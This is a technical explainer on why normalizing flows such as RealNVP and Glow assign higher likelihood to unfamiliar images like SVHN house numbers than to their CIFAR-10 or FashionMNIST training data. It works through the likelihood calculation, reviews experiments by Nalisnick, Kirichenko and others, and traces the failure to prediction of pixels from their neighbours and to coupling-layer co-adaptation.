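# Normalizing flows as out-of-distribution detectors: why their exact likelihoods follow low-level image statistics, and what full dimensionality costs

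## How a normalizing flow computes an exact likelihood and serves as a detector

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that maps data, such as images, to a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. It turns an image into a vector that should look like Gaussian noise, and its inverse turns Gaussian noise into an image, so a flow is also a generator. Unlike most other generators, a trained flow can compute the exact probability density it assigns to any input.

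That density could be used for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means telling inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data (in-distribution inputs) from inputs that come from a different one. A network that sorts photographs into dogs, trucks and horses will also put a picture of a house number into one of those classes, sometimes with high confidence. To catch such inputs, its operators can train a flow on the same photographs and flag images that get low density. This often fails on images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reported that a flow trained on animals and vehicles can give higher density to house numbers than to the kinds of images it was trained on. The competing explanations of that failure refer to particular parts of the density calculation, so the calculation comes first.

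### The change of variables

Write x for an input made of D numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so D is 3,072. The flow f turns x into a latent vector z = f(x) of the same length, and p_Z is the density of the simple base distribution over such vectors. The change-of-variables formula then gives the log density of x:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

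In this literature the left-hand side goes by the name log-likelihood, even when x has nothing to do with the training data.

The first term on the right is the log density of the base distribution at z, the point to which the flow maps x. For a standard Gaussian it equals −(D/2) log 2π − ‖z‖²/2, so it depends only on how far z lies from the origin.

The second is the volume term. The Jacobian ∂f/∂x is the D-by-D matrix of partial derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f changes the volume of a tiny region around x. The formula includes this factor because f moves probability around without creating or destroying any. If f stretches a small box around x to five times its volume, the original box holds the same probability as the stretched one in a fifth of the space, so the density at x is five times the base density at z.

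Training adjusts f to maximize the average of log p(x) over the training set. More stretching raises the volume term, but it also tends to lower the Gaussian term by pushing latent vectors away from the origin.

Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one and depends on the units of measurement. For example, measuring brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 256 multiplies the density of every D-dimensional image by 256 to the power D. As Nalisnick and colleagues point out, one has to integrate the density over some region to get a probability.

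Flows used in practice chain many simple maps, called layers. The Jacobian determinant of the whole chain is the product of the layers' determinants, so the volume term is a sum of log-determinants, each giving the change in log density across one layer.

### One affine coupling layer

The formula is of little use by itself, because a general network has no inverse and the determinant of a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix is slow to compute. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) avoids both problems with a simple layer called the affine coupling layer.

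The layer splits its input into two parts, x_a and x_b, and copies x_a to the output unchanged. It also feeds x_a to a neural network, which returns two numbers for every element of x_b: a log-scale s and a shift t. The layer then scales and shifts x_b, element by element:

$$y_a = x_a, \qquad y_b = x_b \odot \exp(s(x_a)) + t(x_a)$$

The exponential keeps every scale above zero, so no element ever collapses to a constant. Inverting the layer takes no more work than running it. Since y_a is x_a, the same network produces the same s and t from the output, and

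$$x_b = (y_b - t(y_a)) \odot \exp(-s(y_a))$$

The flow does not require inverting the network that computes s and t, so that network can be arbitrarily complex. Dinh and colleagues used a deep convolutional network.

The determinant is just as cheap. In block form the Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ \partial y_b/\partial x_a & \mathrm{diag}(\exp(s(x_a))) \end{pmatrix}$$

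The upper-right block is zero because y_a does not depend on x_b. The matrix is therefore triangular, and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, which are ones followed by the scales. The lower-left block, which holds all the awkward derivatives of the neural network, does not affect the determinant. The log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales, Σ s_j(x_a).

Papers differ in how they write the layer. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) shift before scaling, (x_b + t) ⊙ exp(s). This changes the meaning of t but not the family of maps or the log-determinant. They also use f for the opposite direction, from latent vector to image. With s fixed at zero, the layer only shifts, so its log-determinant is zero and it preserves volume. NICE, the 2014 predecessor of RealNVP, used this design.

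The affine version is still in use. *Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps* (2025), a cosmology paper, estimates the density of feature vectors with four such layers, in which s and t are small three-layer networks.

### Two pixels by hand

The whole calculation fits on a few lines for an "image" of two pixels. Let the flow be

z₁ = x₁,  z₂ = 5(x₂ − x₁)

with a standard Gaussian as base. This is a single coupling layer. It copies x₁, its log-scale is log 5 for every input, and its shift is −5x₁ (or −x₁, if the shift comes before the scaling). The inverse is x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₁ + z₂/5. The Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (−5, 5), so its determinant is 5 and the volume term is log 5 ≈ 1.609 everywhere.

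In two dimensions the log density of the base is −log 2π − (z₁² + z₂²)/2, and log 2π ≈ 1.838. Adding the volume term gives

log p(x) ≈ −0.228 − (z₁² + z₂²)/2

For two particular pairs of pixel values:

| Pixels (x₁, x₂) | Latent (z₁, z₂) | log p_Z(z) | Volume term | log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0) | −1.858 | 1.609 | −0.25 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 3) | −6.358 | 1.609 | −4.75 |

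Multiplying two Gaussian densities confirms these numbers. The flow is equivalent to a model in which x₁ is a standard Gaussian and x₂ is a Gaussian centred on x₁ with standard deviation 0.2. At x₁ = 0.2, the density of x₁ is 0.391. The density of x₂ given x₁ is 1.995 when x₂ equals x₁, and 0.0222 when x₂ is three standard deviations away. The joint densities are therefore 0.780 and 0.0087, with logarithms of −0.25 and −4.75. The density at the first point is about 90 times the density at the second.

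### Stacking layers: RealNVP and Glow

A coupling layer leaves part of its input unchanged, so a flow needs many layers that alternate which part they change. For images, the designer must choose how to divide the pixels into the two parts.

RealNVP, the model of Dinh and colleagues, uses two kinds of mask. The first is a checkerboard mask, with which a layer copies the "black" pixels and transforms the "white" ones, so every transformed pixel has copied pixels directly beside it. After three such layers, a squeeze operation cuts the image into 2 × 2 blocks and stacks the four pixels of each block as channels, turning an s × s × c tensor into an s/2 × s/2 × 4c tensor. Squeezing only rearranges numbers, so it doesn't change the volume. The next three coupling layers use a channel-wise mask, which copies half of the channels and transforms the other half.

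Then half of the dimensions go straight into the latent vector, where their density is computed under the Gaussian, and the other half go through another round at coarser resolution. Carrying every dimension through every layer would take too much memory and computation. The values that exit early hold fine, local detail, while those that stay to the end describe the image at a coarser scale, though not necessarily in terms of its subject. Dinh and colleagues tested this by keeping only the last half of an image's latent variables, then the last quarter, and so on down to 6.25%, replacing the rest with Gaussian noise and running the flow backwards. They judged that the latent variables captured something "more on a graphic level" than a concept, and suspected that the model's heavy use of convolutions was responsible.

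Glow, which Kingma and Dhariwal introduced in *Glow* (2018), keeps the several scales and simplifies the rest. It drops the checkerboard and splits along channels only. Each step of the flow has three parts:

- an "actnorm" layer, which rescales and shifts each channel, with starting values that give the first batch of data zero mean and unit variance;
- a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the c channel values at each position by one learned c × c matrix W;
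- an affine coupling layer.

Glow's convolution replaces the fixed reordering of channels that RealNVP uses to ensure that every dimension eventually influences every other. A reordering is a special case of multiplication by the convolution's weight matrix W. For a tensor of height h and width w, the convolution adds h · w · log|det W| to the volume term, and actnorm adds a similar expression computed from its own scales. Both values are the same for every image once training ends, so only the coupling layers can make Glow's volume term differ between images.

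The standard test bed for such models is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Kingma and Dhariwal used three scales for it, with 32 steps at each, or 96 in all. The first squeeze turns 32 × 32 × 3 into 16 × 16 × 12, and after 32 steps half of those values, 1,536 numbers, go to the latent vector. The second scale works on 8 × 8 × 24 and adds 768 numbers to the vector. The third works on 4 × 4 × 48 and adds all 768 of its numbers at the end. The total is 3,072, the same as in the input, because an invertible map cannot discard a dimension, however little that dimension has to do with the content of the picture.

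### Whole-number pixels, added noise and bits per dimension

Image files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A continuous density fitted to these values can place ever narrower, taller spikes on each whole number, and its likelihood then grows without limit even though the model has learned nothing about images. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, note that this can happen even on test data.

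The usual remedy is dequantization: add to each pixel a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and train on the result. Each stored image x now stands for a unit cube of noisy images x + u. The integral of the model's density over that cube is a true probability,

$$P(x) = \int_{[0,1)^D} p(x+u)\,du$$

and cannot exceed one. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log p(x + u) over the noise is never larger than log P(x). So the training objective has a ceiling, and the spikes no longer pay.

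A flow's likelihood is therefore exact only for the noisy image. For the image as stored in the file, the flow gives a lower bound on the log-probability. Ho, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Flow++* that the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the added noise and the model's own distribution inside the cube. With uniform noise, the gap closes only if the model's density is flat within each cube, which is an unnatural requirement for a smooth neural network. They trained a second flow to supply better noise. Switching back to uniform noise in a partly trained CIFAR-10 model worsened the result by about 0.127 bits per dimension, or some 390 bits per image.

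The noise also makes the score slightly random, because each pass through the network draws new noise and yields a different latent vector. Ho and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scored 3.12 bits per dimension with one noise sample per image and 3.08 with 16,384 samples, weighted to tighten the bound on the likelihood.

Bits per dimension, the unit of those figures, is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by D:

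$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

Lower values mean higher likelihood. The formula assumes pixels on the 0-to-256 scale. Rescaling them to the range 0 to 1 means adding 8 to the result to correct for the change of units. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the result as the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value. An uncompressed colour value takes 8 bits, compared with 3.49 for RealNVP and 3.35 for Glow on CIFAR-10.

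Dividing the log-likelihood by D makes large differences look small. The gap between RealNVP and Glow is 0.14 bits per dimension, or about 430 bits per image. If two images differ by even 0.01 bits per dimension, the total difference is 31 bits, which means the model assigns one image roughly two billion times the density of the other.

### Why exactness appealed

Some other deep generative models, such as variational autoencoders (VAEs), do not provide an exact likelihood. A VAE generates an image by decoding a latent vector, and many latent vectors could have produced the same image. The image's likelihood is an integral over all of them, which is intractable for a model of realistic size, so training and evaluation rely on a lower bound. The bound may be tight for one image and loose for another, so ranking images by it mixes differences in likelihood with differences in tightness.

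A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones, and neither network assigns a likelihood to a given image. *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015) instead estimates likelihood with a Parzen window, which places a small Gaussian on each of many generated samples and evaluates the density of their sum. Theis and colleagues showed that this estimate is unreliable. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it scored samples from a crude clustering model higher (313 nats) than samples from the true distribution (243 nats). Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out of their comparison because evaluating a GAN's likelihood was an open problem.

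Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN, which predict each pixel from the ones before it, also have exact likelihoods. The best of them beat the flows of their time on bits per dimension. PixelRNN, the main model of *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, needs 3.00 on CIFAR-10. But autoregressive models generate images slowly, one value at a time, and have no latent vector to inspect. With a flow, researchers can examine the position of z and the volume term separately, which is partly why research on failed detection has concentrated on flows.

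A flow's likelihood is exact in the sense that the density defined by its parameters is computed without error. That density may still differ from the distribution of real images, and a good average likelihood is weaker evidence of a match than one might expect. Theis and colleagues show this with a mixture that gives an excellent model 1% of the weight and white noise the other 99%. Nearly every sample from the mixture is noise, yet the log-likelihood of any image falls by at most log 100, about 4.61 nats, compared with the excellent model alone. On CIFAR-10 that is 0.002 bits per dimension, too small a difference to show up in a table of results.

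### From density to detector

The idea of rejecting low-density inputs is two decades older than RealNVP. Nalisnick and colleagues trace it to Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop wrote that industrial users could not be sure a trained network would stay reliable in routine operation, and he named novel inputs as an important potential source of errors. He proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and demonstrated it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. In the version later work adopted, one fits a density to the training inputs and refuses a prediction wherever that density is too low, because the network probably saw too few examples there to be trusted.

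Others had ideas similar to Bishop's. *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* (1992) describes a classifier that uses density estimates to reject kinds of fault absent from its training data, and tests it on a NASA problem. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (1994), Roberts and Tarassenko fitted a mixture of Gaussians to "normal" medical signals and applied a threshold to detect epileptic seizures.

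Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, also describes using the classifier's own confidence, by rejecting an input when the largest class probability falls below a threshold. This catches inputs that lie between two classes but not inputs that lie far from both, as his textbook case of two Gaussian classes shows. If the means are −1 and 1, both standard deviations are 1 and the classes are equally frequent, the probability of the second class given x is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). At x = 10, nine standard deviations from the nearer mean, this probability is within about two parts in a billion of 1, while the density of the inputs is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Bayes' theorem divides by the density of x to obtain the class probabilities, so the output does not include the density, which would have shown that the input was unusual.

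To use a flow as a detector, one must also choose a threshold. In the standard recipe, described by Kirichenko and colleagues, one computes the log-likelihoods of in-distribution validation images that were not used in training, then sets the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is the value that 5% of those images fall below. Any new image below it counts as OOD. Much of the recipe's appeal is that it needs no examples of unfamiliar data, since nobody can list in advance everything that might turn up.

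In the two-pixel model, the threshold has a closed form. If the data follow the model, the chance that a pair scores more than r below the maximum of −0.228 is exp(−r). Setting that chance to 5% gives r = log 20 ≈ 3.00 and a cut-off of about −3.22. The pair (0.2, 0.2) scores −0.25 and passes. The detector flags the pair (0.2, 0.8), which scores −4.75, lower than all but about 1% of pairs from the model.

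Researchers often compare detectors across all thresholds using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a random in-distribution input has a higher likelihood than a random OOD input. Suppose three in-distribution images have log-likelihoods of −1, −3 and −4 and two OOD images have −2 and −5. The in-distribution image has the higher value in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

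AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so for images of the same size, log-likelihood and negative bits per dimension give the same result. The same flow can have a high AUROC against one OOD set and a low one against another. A value well below 0.5 means that, in most pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD image, the flow assigns the OOD image the higher likelihood. Reversing the decision rule would correct this for that OOD set, but the user would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

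## The failure: unfamiliar images score higher than the training images

In 2017, a panel at a workshop on approximate Bayesian inference still supported rejecting low-density inputs, and suggested using deep generative models to do it. Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind tested the idea the following year. For several standard pairs of image data sets, they found that models gave higher density to the other data set than to their own training data, the opposite of what they expected from a well-calibrated model.

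### Two Glow models and two sets of digits

They trained a Glow with 24 coupling layers, small enough to fit on one GPU, on CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, close to the full-size model's 3.35. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of cropped photographs of digits that, like CIFAR-10's images, are in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. They trained a second Glow on FashionMNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale thumbnails of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have the same format. For comparison, they also trained a Glow on each set of digits.

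| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test | 1.262 |

Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the Glow trained on photographs assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs, and the one trained on clothes assigned higher likelihood to digits than to clothes. Some later papers call this reversal likelihood inversion.

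The gap between CIFAR-10 test images and house numbers is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over all 3,072 dimensions. Averaged on a log scale, the model's density at a house number is roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times its density at a CIFAR-10 image. The clothing model's gap is 1.125 bits per dimension. Its images have only 784 dimensions, so the total gap is smaller, but it is still 882 bits.

Overfitting does not explain this. The CIFAR-10 model gives its training images higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images, but only by 0.078 bits per dimension, or 240 bits per image, and it scores house numbers far above both. A few outliers do not explain it either, because in the histograms that Nalisnick and colleagues plotted, the whole distribution of house numbers sits to the right of the photographs.

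Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently found the same inversion. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.075 against SVHN, where 0 would be a complete inversion.

Even so, a flow trained on CIFAR-10 does not generate images of house numbers when sampled. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) treat this as the central puzzle in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, since the model assigns these images higher density than its training data. The two facts are compatible because a density is not a probability, but they make the result harder to interpret.

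### Other data, swapped roles and other models

Nalisnick and colleagues also found the inversion on larger data sets. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to its training data. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, did the same. It also gave higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and to CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes, though by a much smaller margin. They report the same behaviour for RealNVP.

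The effect disappears when the data sets swap roles. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN, and a Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST lower likelihood than MNIST, as a detector should. Nalisnick and colleagues show this in histograms. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports AUROCs for a continuous flow, which transforms an image by solving a differential equation instead of passing it through a stack of layers. Its AUROC was 0.105 when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and 0.980 in the reverse direction.

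House numbers score higher than photographs whichever of the two sets the flow was trained on, and handwritten digits score higher than clothes in the same way. The detector therefore ranks the images correctly when the flow was trained on the higher-scoring set. Even an AUROC of 0.980 may have the same cause as the detector's failures.

The choice of training set has some effect. SVHN images need 2.389 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model and 2.057 under a model trained on SVHN, so training on SVHN raises their log-density by about 1,020 bits. That is less than a third of the 3,300-bit gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 images under the CIFAR-10 model. The ranking seems to come mostly from some property of the images that a flow learns from either dataset.

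In other cases, the likelihood fails to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, using it to detect upside-down CIFAR-10 images gave an AUROC of 0.506, about the same as guessing. Zhang and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives CIFAR-100 almost the same distribution of likelihoods as CIFAR-10.

Some other unfamiliar images are easy to detect. Choi and colleagues' model separated random noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly, and it reached 0.938 against small ImageNet pictures and 0.756 against CelebA. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow assigned noise 15.773 bits per dimension, about twice the 8 bits of an uncompressed colour value. But it assigned only 0.589 bits per dimension to a uniform mid-grey square, which resembles nothing in CIFAR-10, so a test with noise alone would have missed this failure.

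To find out whether flows were the problem, Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the two main comparisons with a PixelCNN and a VAE, neither of which uses a change of variables. In all four histograms, the unfamiliar images shifted toward higher likelihoods. Other groups confirmed the PixelCNN result. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) used PixelCNN++, a refined version, and measured an AUROC of 0.095 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.089 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reports 0.113 and 0.074 for the same pairs. The evidence for VAEs is weaker. Choi and colleagues' VAE, trained on FashionMNIST, scored 0.423 against MNIST, which is worse than guessing but far from a complete reversal.

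These models date from 2018 and the years just after, but the problem persists in newer flows. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) got an AUROC of 0.026 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with a residual flow, a later design without coupling layers. That inversion is more robust than the one for FashionMNIST against MNIST, which did not appear in their runs, perhaps because they enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the grey channel three times.

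### Which term of the likelihood is responsible?

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a base-density term and a volume term, so Nalisnick and colleagues could plot the two separately. For the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the base density behaved more or less as it should. It was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, which means that their latent vectors lay slightly farther from the origin. But the volume term was higher for house numbers, because the flow stretches the space around them more than the space around photographs, and this difference more than made up for the lower base density.

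There was also a theoretical reason to suspect the volume term. Maximizing it rewards the flow for large derivatives, which make small changes in the pixels produce large changes in the latent vector. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the long-standing practice of penalizing large derivatives in neural networks because small changes in the input are probably noise.

They also derived a bound to show how dimension enters. Suppose that f never moves two inputs more than L times as far apart as they were. Then the volume term cannot exceed D log L, and the standard Gaussian's log density cannot exceed its value at the origin, so

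$$\log p(x) \le -\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi + D\log L$$

As D grows, the Gaussian part becomes more negative, while the volume part becomes more positive if L is larger than one. In a test on "two moons", a toy data set of points on two interlocking crescents, the two coordinates were repeated until each point had up to 100. The two terms of a trained flow moved apart as the number of coordinates increased. However, a bound only limits what a flow can do, so it does not show that the volume term causes the inversion on images.

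The code that Kingma and Dhariwal released for Glow offers a partial check. It computes each scale in a coupling layer with a sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1, instead of the exponential in the published formula. Such a layer can only shrink volume, so its log-determinant is never positive. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, this version doesn't fix the overconfidence on OOD images either. But its volume term can still differ between images, and those differences affect how the images rank.

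So they built a flow in which the volume term cannot differ at all. They removed the scales from Glow's coupling layers, leaving only the shifts, and kept the 1×1 convolutions, whose log-determinant is the same for every image. The log-likelihood of this constant-volume Glow reduces to

$$\log p(x) = C - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$$

where C is the same for all images. The only thing left to rank by is the distance of the latent vector from the origin.

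House numbers still got higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images. In this model, that means their latent vectors tend to lie closer to the origin, so the excess density comes from the base density. In the ordinary Glow, their latent vectors lay slightly farther from the origin than those of the training images, and the excess came from the volume term. The failure therefore doesn't require a volume term that varies between images.

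The split of the likelihood between the two terms may vary even among ordinary Glows. Choi and colleagues, whose models kept the scales, describe the latent vectors of SVHN images as lying inside the shell formed by those of CIFAR-10, the opposite of what Nalisnick and colleagues saw. Training maximizes only the sum of the two terms, so it makes sense to look for the cause in what both kinds of flow learn about images. For the constant-volume model, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the inversion to the smaller variance of SVHN's pixels.

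They ruled out two other simple remedies. The first was to stop training early, in case the flow was a good detector at first and got worse later. They plotted bits per dimension for both data sets over the course of training, and house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. The second was to average over models. They trained five Glows from different random starting points and averaged the likelihoods, but the gap barely changed, so it was probably not an accident of one training run.

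### What a likelihood filter lets through

Nalisnick and colleagues suggested, among other uses, that a generative model could filter a classifier's inputs for safety. For a rough estimate of how well this would work, suppose the filter is set to reject 5% of familiar photographs, and the log-likelihoods of the photographs and house numbers follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match Choi and colleagues' AUROC of 0.075. The average house number then scores about 2 standard deviations above the average photograph. The threshold is 1.6 standard deviations below the average photograph and 3.7 below the average house number, so the filter would reject one photograph in 20 but only about one house number in 8,600.

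Raising the threshold doesn't fix the filter. On both of their image pairs, Ren and colleagues found that a threshold with an 80% true-positive rate also had a false-positive rate of 100%, to three decimal places.

The operators of such a filter might not notice that it lets nearly all the house numbers through to the classifier. Their validation images come from the familiar distribution, and on those the filter raises false alarms at the intended rate. Without the filter, they would at least know that nothing was screening the inputs.

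In medicine, such an error can harm patients. Ren and colleagues give the example of identifying bacteria from DNA to diagnose infections such as sepsis. Biologists keep discovering new bacteria, and a classifier trained only on the old ones may confidently assign a new one to the wrong class. A detector is meant to catch the new bacterium so that the wrong answer doesn't reach a doctor.

Unfamiliar images can get past the filter even when nobody designed them to. Researchers already knew that someone with access to a generative model could craft inputs to which it gives very high likelihood, but SVHN is an ordinary public data set. Nalisnick and colleagues urged caution about using these models on unfamiliar inputs or in "unprotected user-facing systems".

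Engineers still build likelihood filters, with that caution in mind. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes one that protects an intrusion detection system for energy networks from attackers who try to copy it by sending synthetic queries. The filter flags queries whose likelihood under a flow falls below the range of legitimate ones. The paper warns that the direction of the likelihood has to be calibrated for each model and dataset, citing the inversion between CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the reason.

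## First explanation: the network learns to predict pixels from their neighbours

Flows assign higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs whichever of the two sets they were trained on, so the cause is probably something they learn from either set. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that flows learn to predict pixels from other pixels. Coupling layers make this easy to learn, and it works at least as well on house numbers as on photographs. In their view, maximum-likelihood training has only a limited influence on which unfamiliar images get high likelihoods. The flow's inductive bias, which is the preference for some solutions over others built into its architecture and training procedure, matters more.

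Their own models show the usual inversion. Trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, RealNVP had an AUROC of 0.060 and Glow 0.055. RealNVP and Glow scored 0.063 and 0.064 for CelebA against SVHN, and 0.108 and 0.133 for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

### Why likelihood rewards accurate prediction

In the form that Kirichenko and colleagues use, an affine coupling layer copies x_a and replaces x_b with (x_b + t) ⊙ exp(s), where s and t depend only on x_a. The log-scales s add to the volume term, so training increases them. But larger scales also make the outputs larger, which moves the latent vector away from the origin and lowers its Gaussian density. The layer can combine large scales with small outputs only if x_b + t is close to zero, so −t has to be a good prediction of the masked pixels x_b, which the network computing t does not receive as input.

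The trade-off is easy to work out for a single pixel value that goes straight from the layer into the latent vector. Call the prediction error e = x_b + t. Apart from a constant, this value adds

$$s - \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^2\exp(2s)$$

to the log-likelihood. The network has to set s without access to e. The best choice on average is exp(s) = 1/σ, where σ is the root-mean-square error to be expected given x_a, and the average contribution is then −log σ − ½. Halving the error therefore adds log 2, or one bit, for every value predicted. The scale of 5 in the two-pixel calculation was the inverse of a standard deviation of 0.2 for the same reason.

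Nalisnick and colleagues found a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. By this measure, prediction errors about half as large on house numbers would produce that gap. This is only a rough estimate because a real flow chains dozens of layers, but it helps explain a density ratio of 10⁹⁹⁴.

The same reasoning applies to their constant-volume Glow, where the inversion persisted without any scaling (s fixed at zero). In that model, a smaller prediction error gives a smaller latent value, so images with easily predicted pixels end up closer to the origin, as the house numbers did.

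### Neighbouring pixels are enough

With a checkerboard mask, every pixel that a layer transforms is next to pixels that the layer copies. In most images a pixel has nearly the same colour as its neighbours, so the network can predict it well with little more than interpolation, whatever the image shows. Channel-wise masks have the same effect because a squeeze puts neighbouring pixels in different channels, so the network still predicts pixels from their neighbours when it predicts one channel from another.

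To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the outputs of individual layers. They trained a small RealNVP with two coupling layers on FashionMNIST and gave it MNIST digits. Its networks predicted the masked pixels well on both data sets, even though they had not been trained on digits. The scales were especially large in the background and in big patches of one colour, where prediction is easy because a pixel surrounded by black is almost always black. A RealNVP trained on ImageNet photographs behaved the same way on CelebA portraits, and the shifts of its first layers closely matched the input for both data sets.

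This would also explain why simple images get higher likelihoods than the training data. House numbers and the backgrounds of handwritten digits contain large patches of uniform colour, where pixels are easier to predict from their neighbours than in fur or foliage.

### Layers that pass information to each other

If prediction from neighbours were the whole mechanism, hiding the neighbours should disable it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a three-layer RealNVP on FashionMNIST with a horizontal mask, so that each layer updates the bottom half of the image from the top half, or the reverse.

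The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly and hardly changed the image. The second layer had to predict the top half from the bottom half, and it reproduced the top half almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits. The third layer did equally well on the bottom half. A network trained only on images of clothes cannot work out the top of a 7 from its lower part, so the second layer must have had other information about the top half. They propose that the first layer encodes this information in the bottom half while transforming it, and the second layer decodes it. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

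A shift does not change volume, so a layer can store information in the pixels it updates without changing the volume term. The next layer can then use large scales because its prediction is accurate. This co-adaptation also doesn't depend much on what the image shows, since a code that can carry the outline of a shirt can apparently carry the outline of a digit too. Kirichenko and colleagues demonstrated co-adaptation only with horizontal masks, where it is easy to see. They hypothesise that it also operates under the standard masks, together with prediction from neighbours.

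### Edges that survive in the latent vector

A flow that had captured everything about an image would turn it into pure noise. Kirichenko and colleagues undid the squeeze operations to arrange each latent vector in the shape of the original image. The edges of a digit were still visible after it passed through a RealNVP trained on clothes, and they became clearer in an average over 40 latent vectors, each computed with fresh dequantization noise. House numbers remained recognizable in the latent space of a RealNVP trained on CelebA, and so did some edges of the CelebA portraits. Each part of the latent vector corresponds to a place in the picture rather than to a property such as "contains a face".

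In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues took the same CelebA model, randomly resampled the latent variables for a 10-by-10 square in the middle of an image, and ran the flow backwards. The rest of the image came back almost unchanged, and a face appeared in the square, even when the image came from SVHN or CIFAR-10. So the flow has learned a good deal about faces, but this knowledge affects the likelihood too little to lower the score of an image of a house number. They leave open how flows that score images mainly by graphical detail can still produce samples that resemble their training data.

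### Changing the masks and narrowing the networks

Visualizations can only suggest a cause. A better test is to change the architecture while keeping the data and training objective the same, and see whether the ranking changes.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared checkerboard and horizontal masks with a cycle-mask, which they designed to suppress co-adaptation. They used RealNVP models of the same size, with eight coupling layers and no squeezes. The cycle-mask divides the image into quadrants, and each layer updates one quadrant using the previous one. Information about a quadrant therefore has to pass through the other three before it can help to predict that quadrant again.

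They also tried limiting the networks that compute s and t by inserting a bottleneck in the middle of each one. The bottleneck is a pair of fully connected layers that compresses the signal to l numbers and expands it again. If l is small, the network can't pass on enough detail to reproduce its input. They tried l values of 100, 50 and 10 for FashionMNIST and 150, 80 and 30 for CelebA.

| Change to RealNVP | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CelebA against SVHN |
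|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST higher | SVHN higher |
| Horizontal mask | MNIST still higher on average, ranking improved | SVHN still higher on average, ranking improved |
| Cycle-mask | FashionMNIST higher on average | Similar, SVHN slightly higher |
| Bottleneck | FashionMNIST higher, with less overlap at widths 50 and 10 than at 100 | Ranking improved, SVHN still slightly higher |

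The interventions worked on FashionMNIST. Narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of the digits and barely changed that of the clothes. At width 10, the networks could no longer predict a digit's masked pixels accurately, and the middle layers' scales and shifts for digits began to look like clothes. Since only the architecture had changed, this is strong evidence that architecture can determine the outcome.

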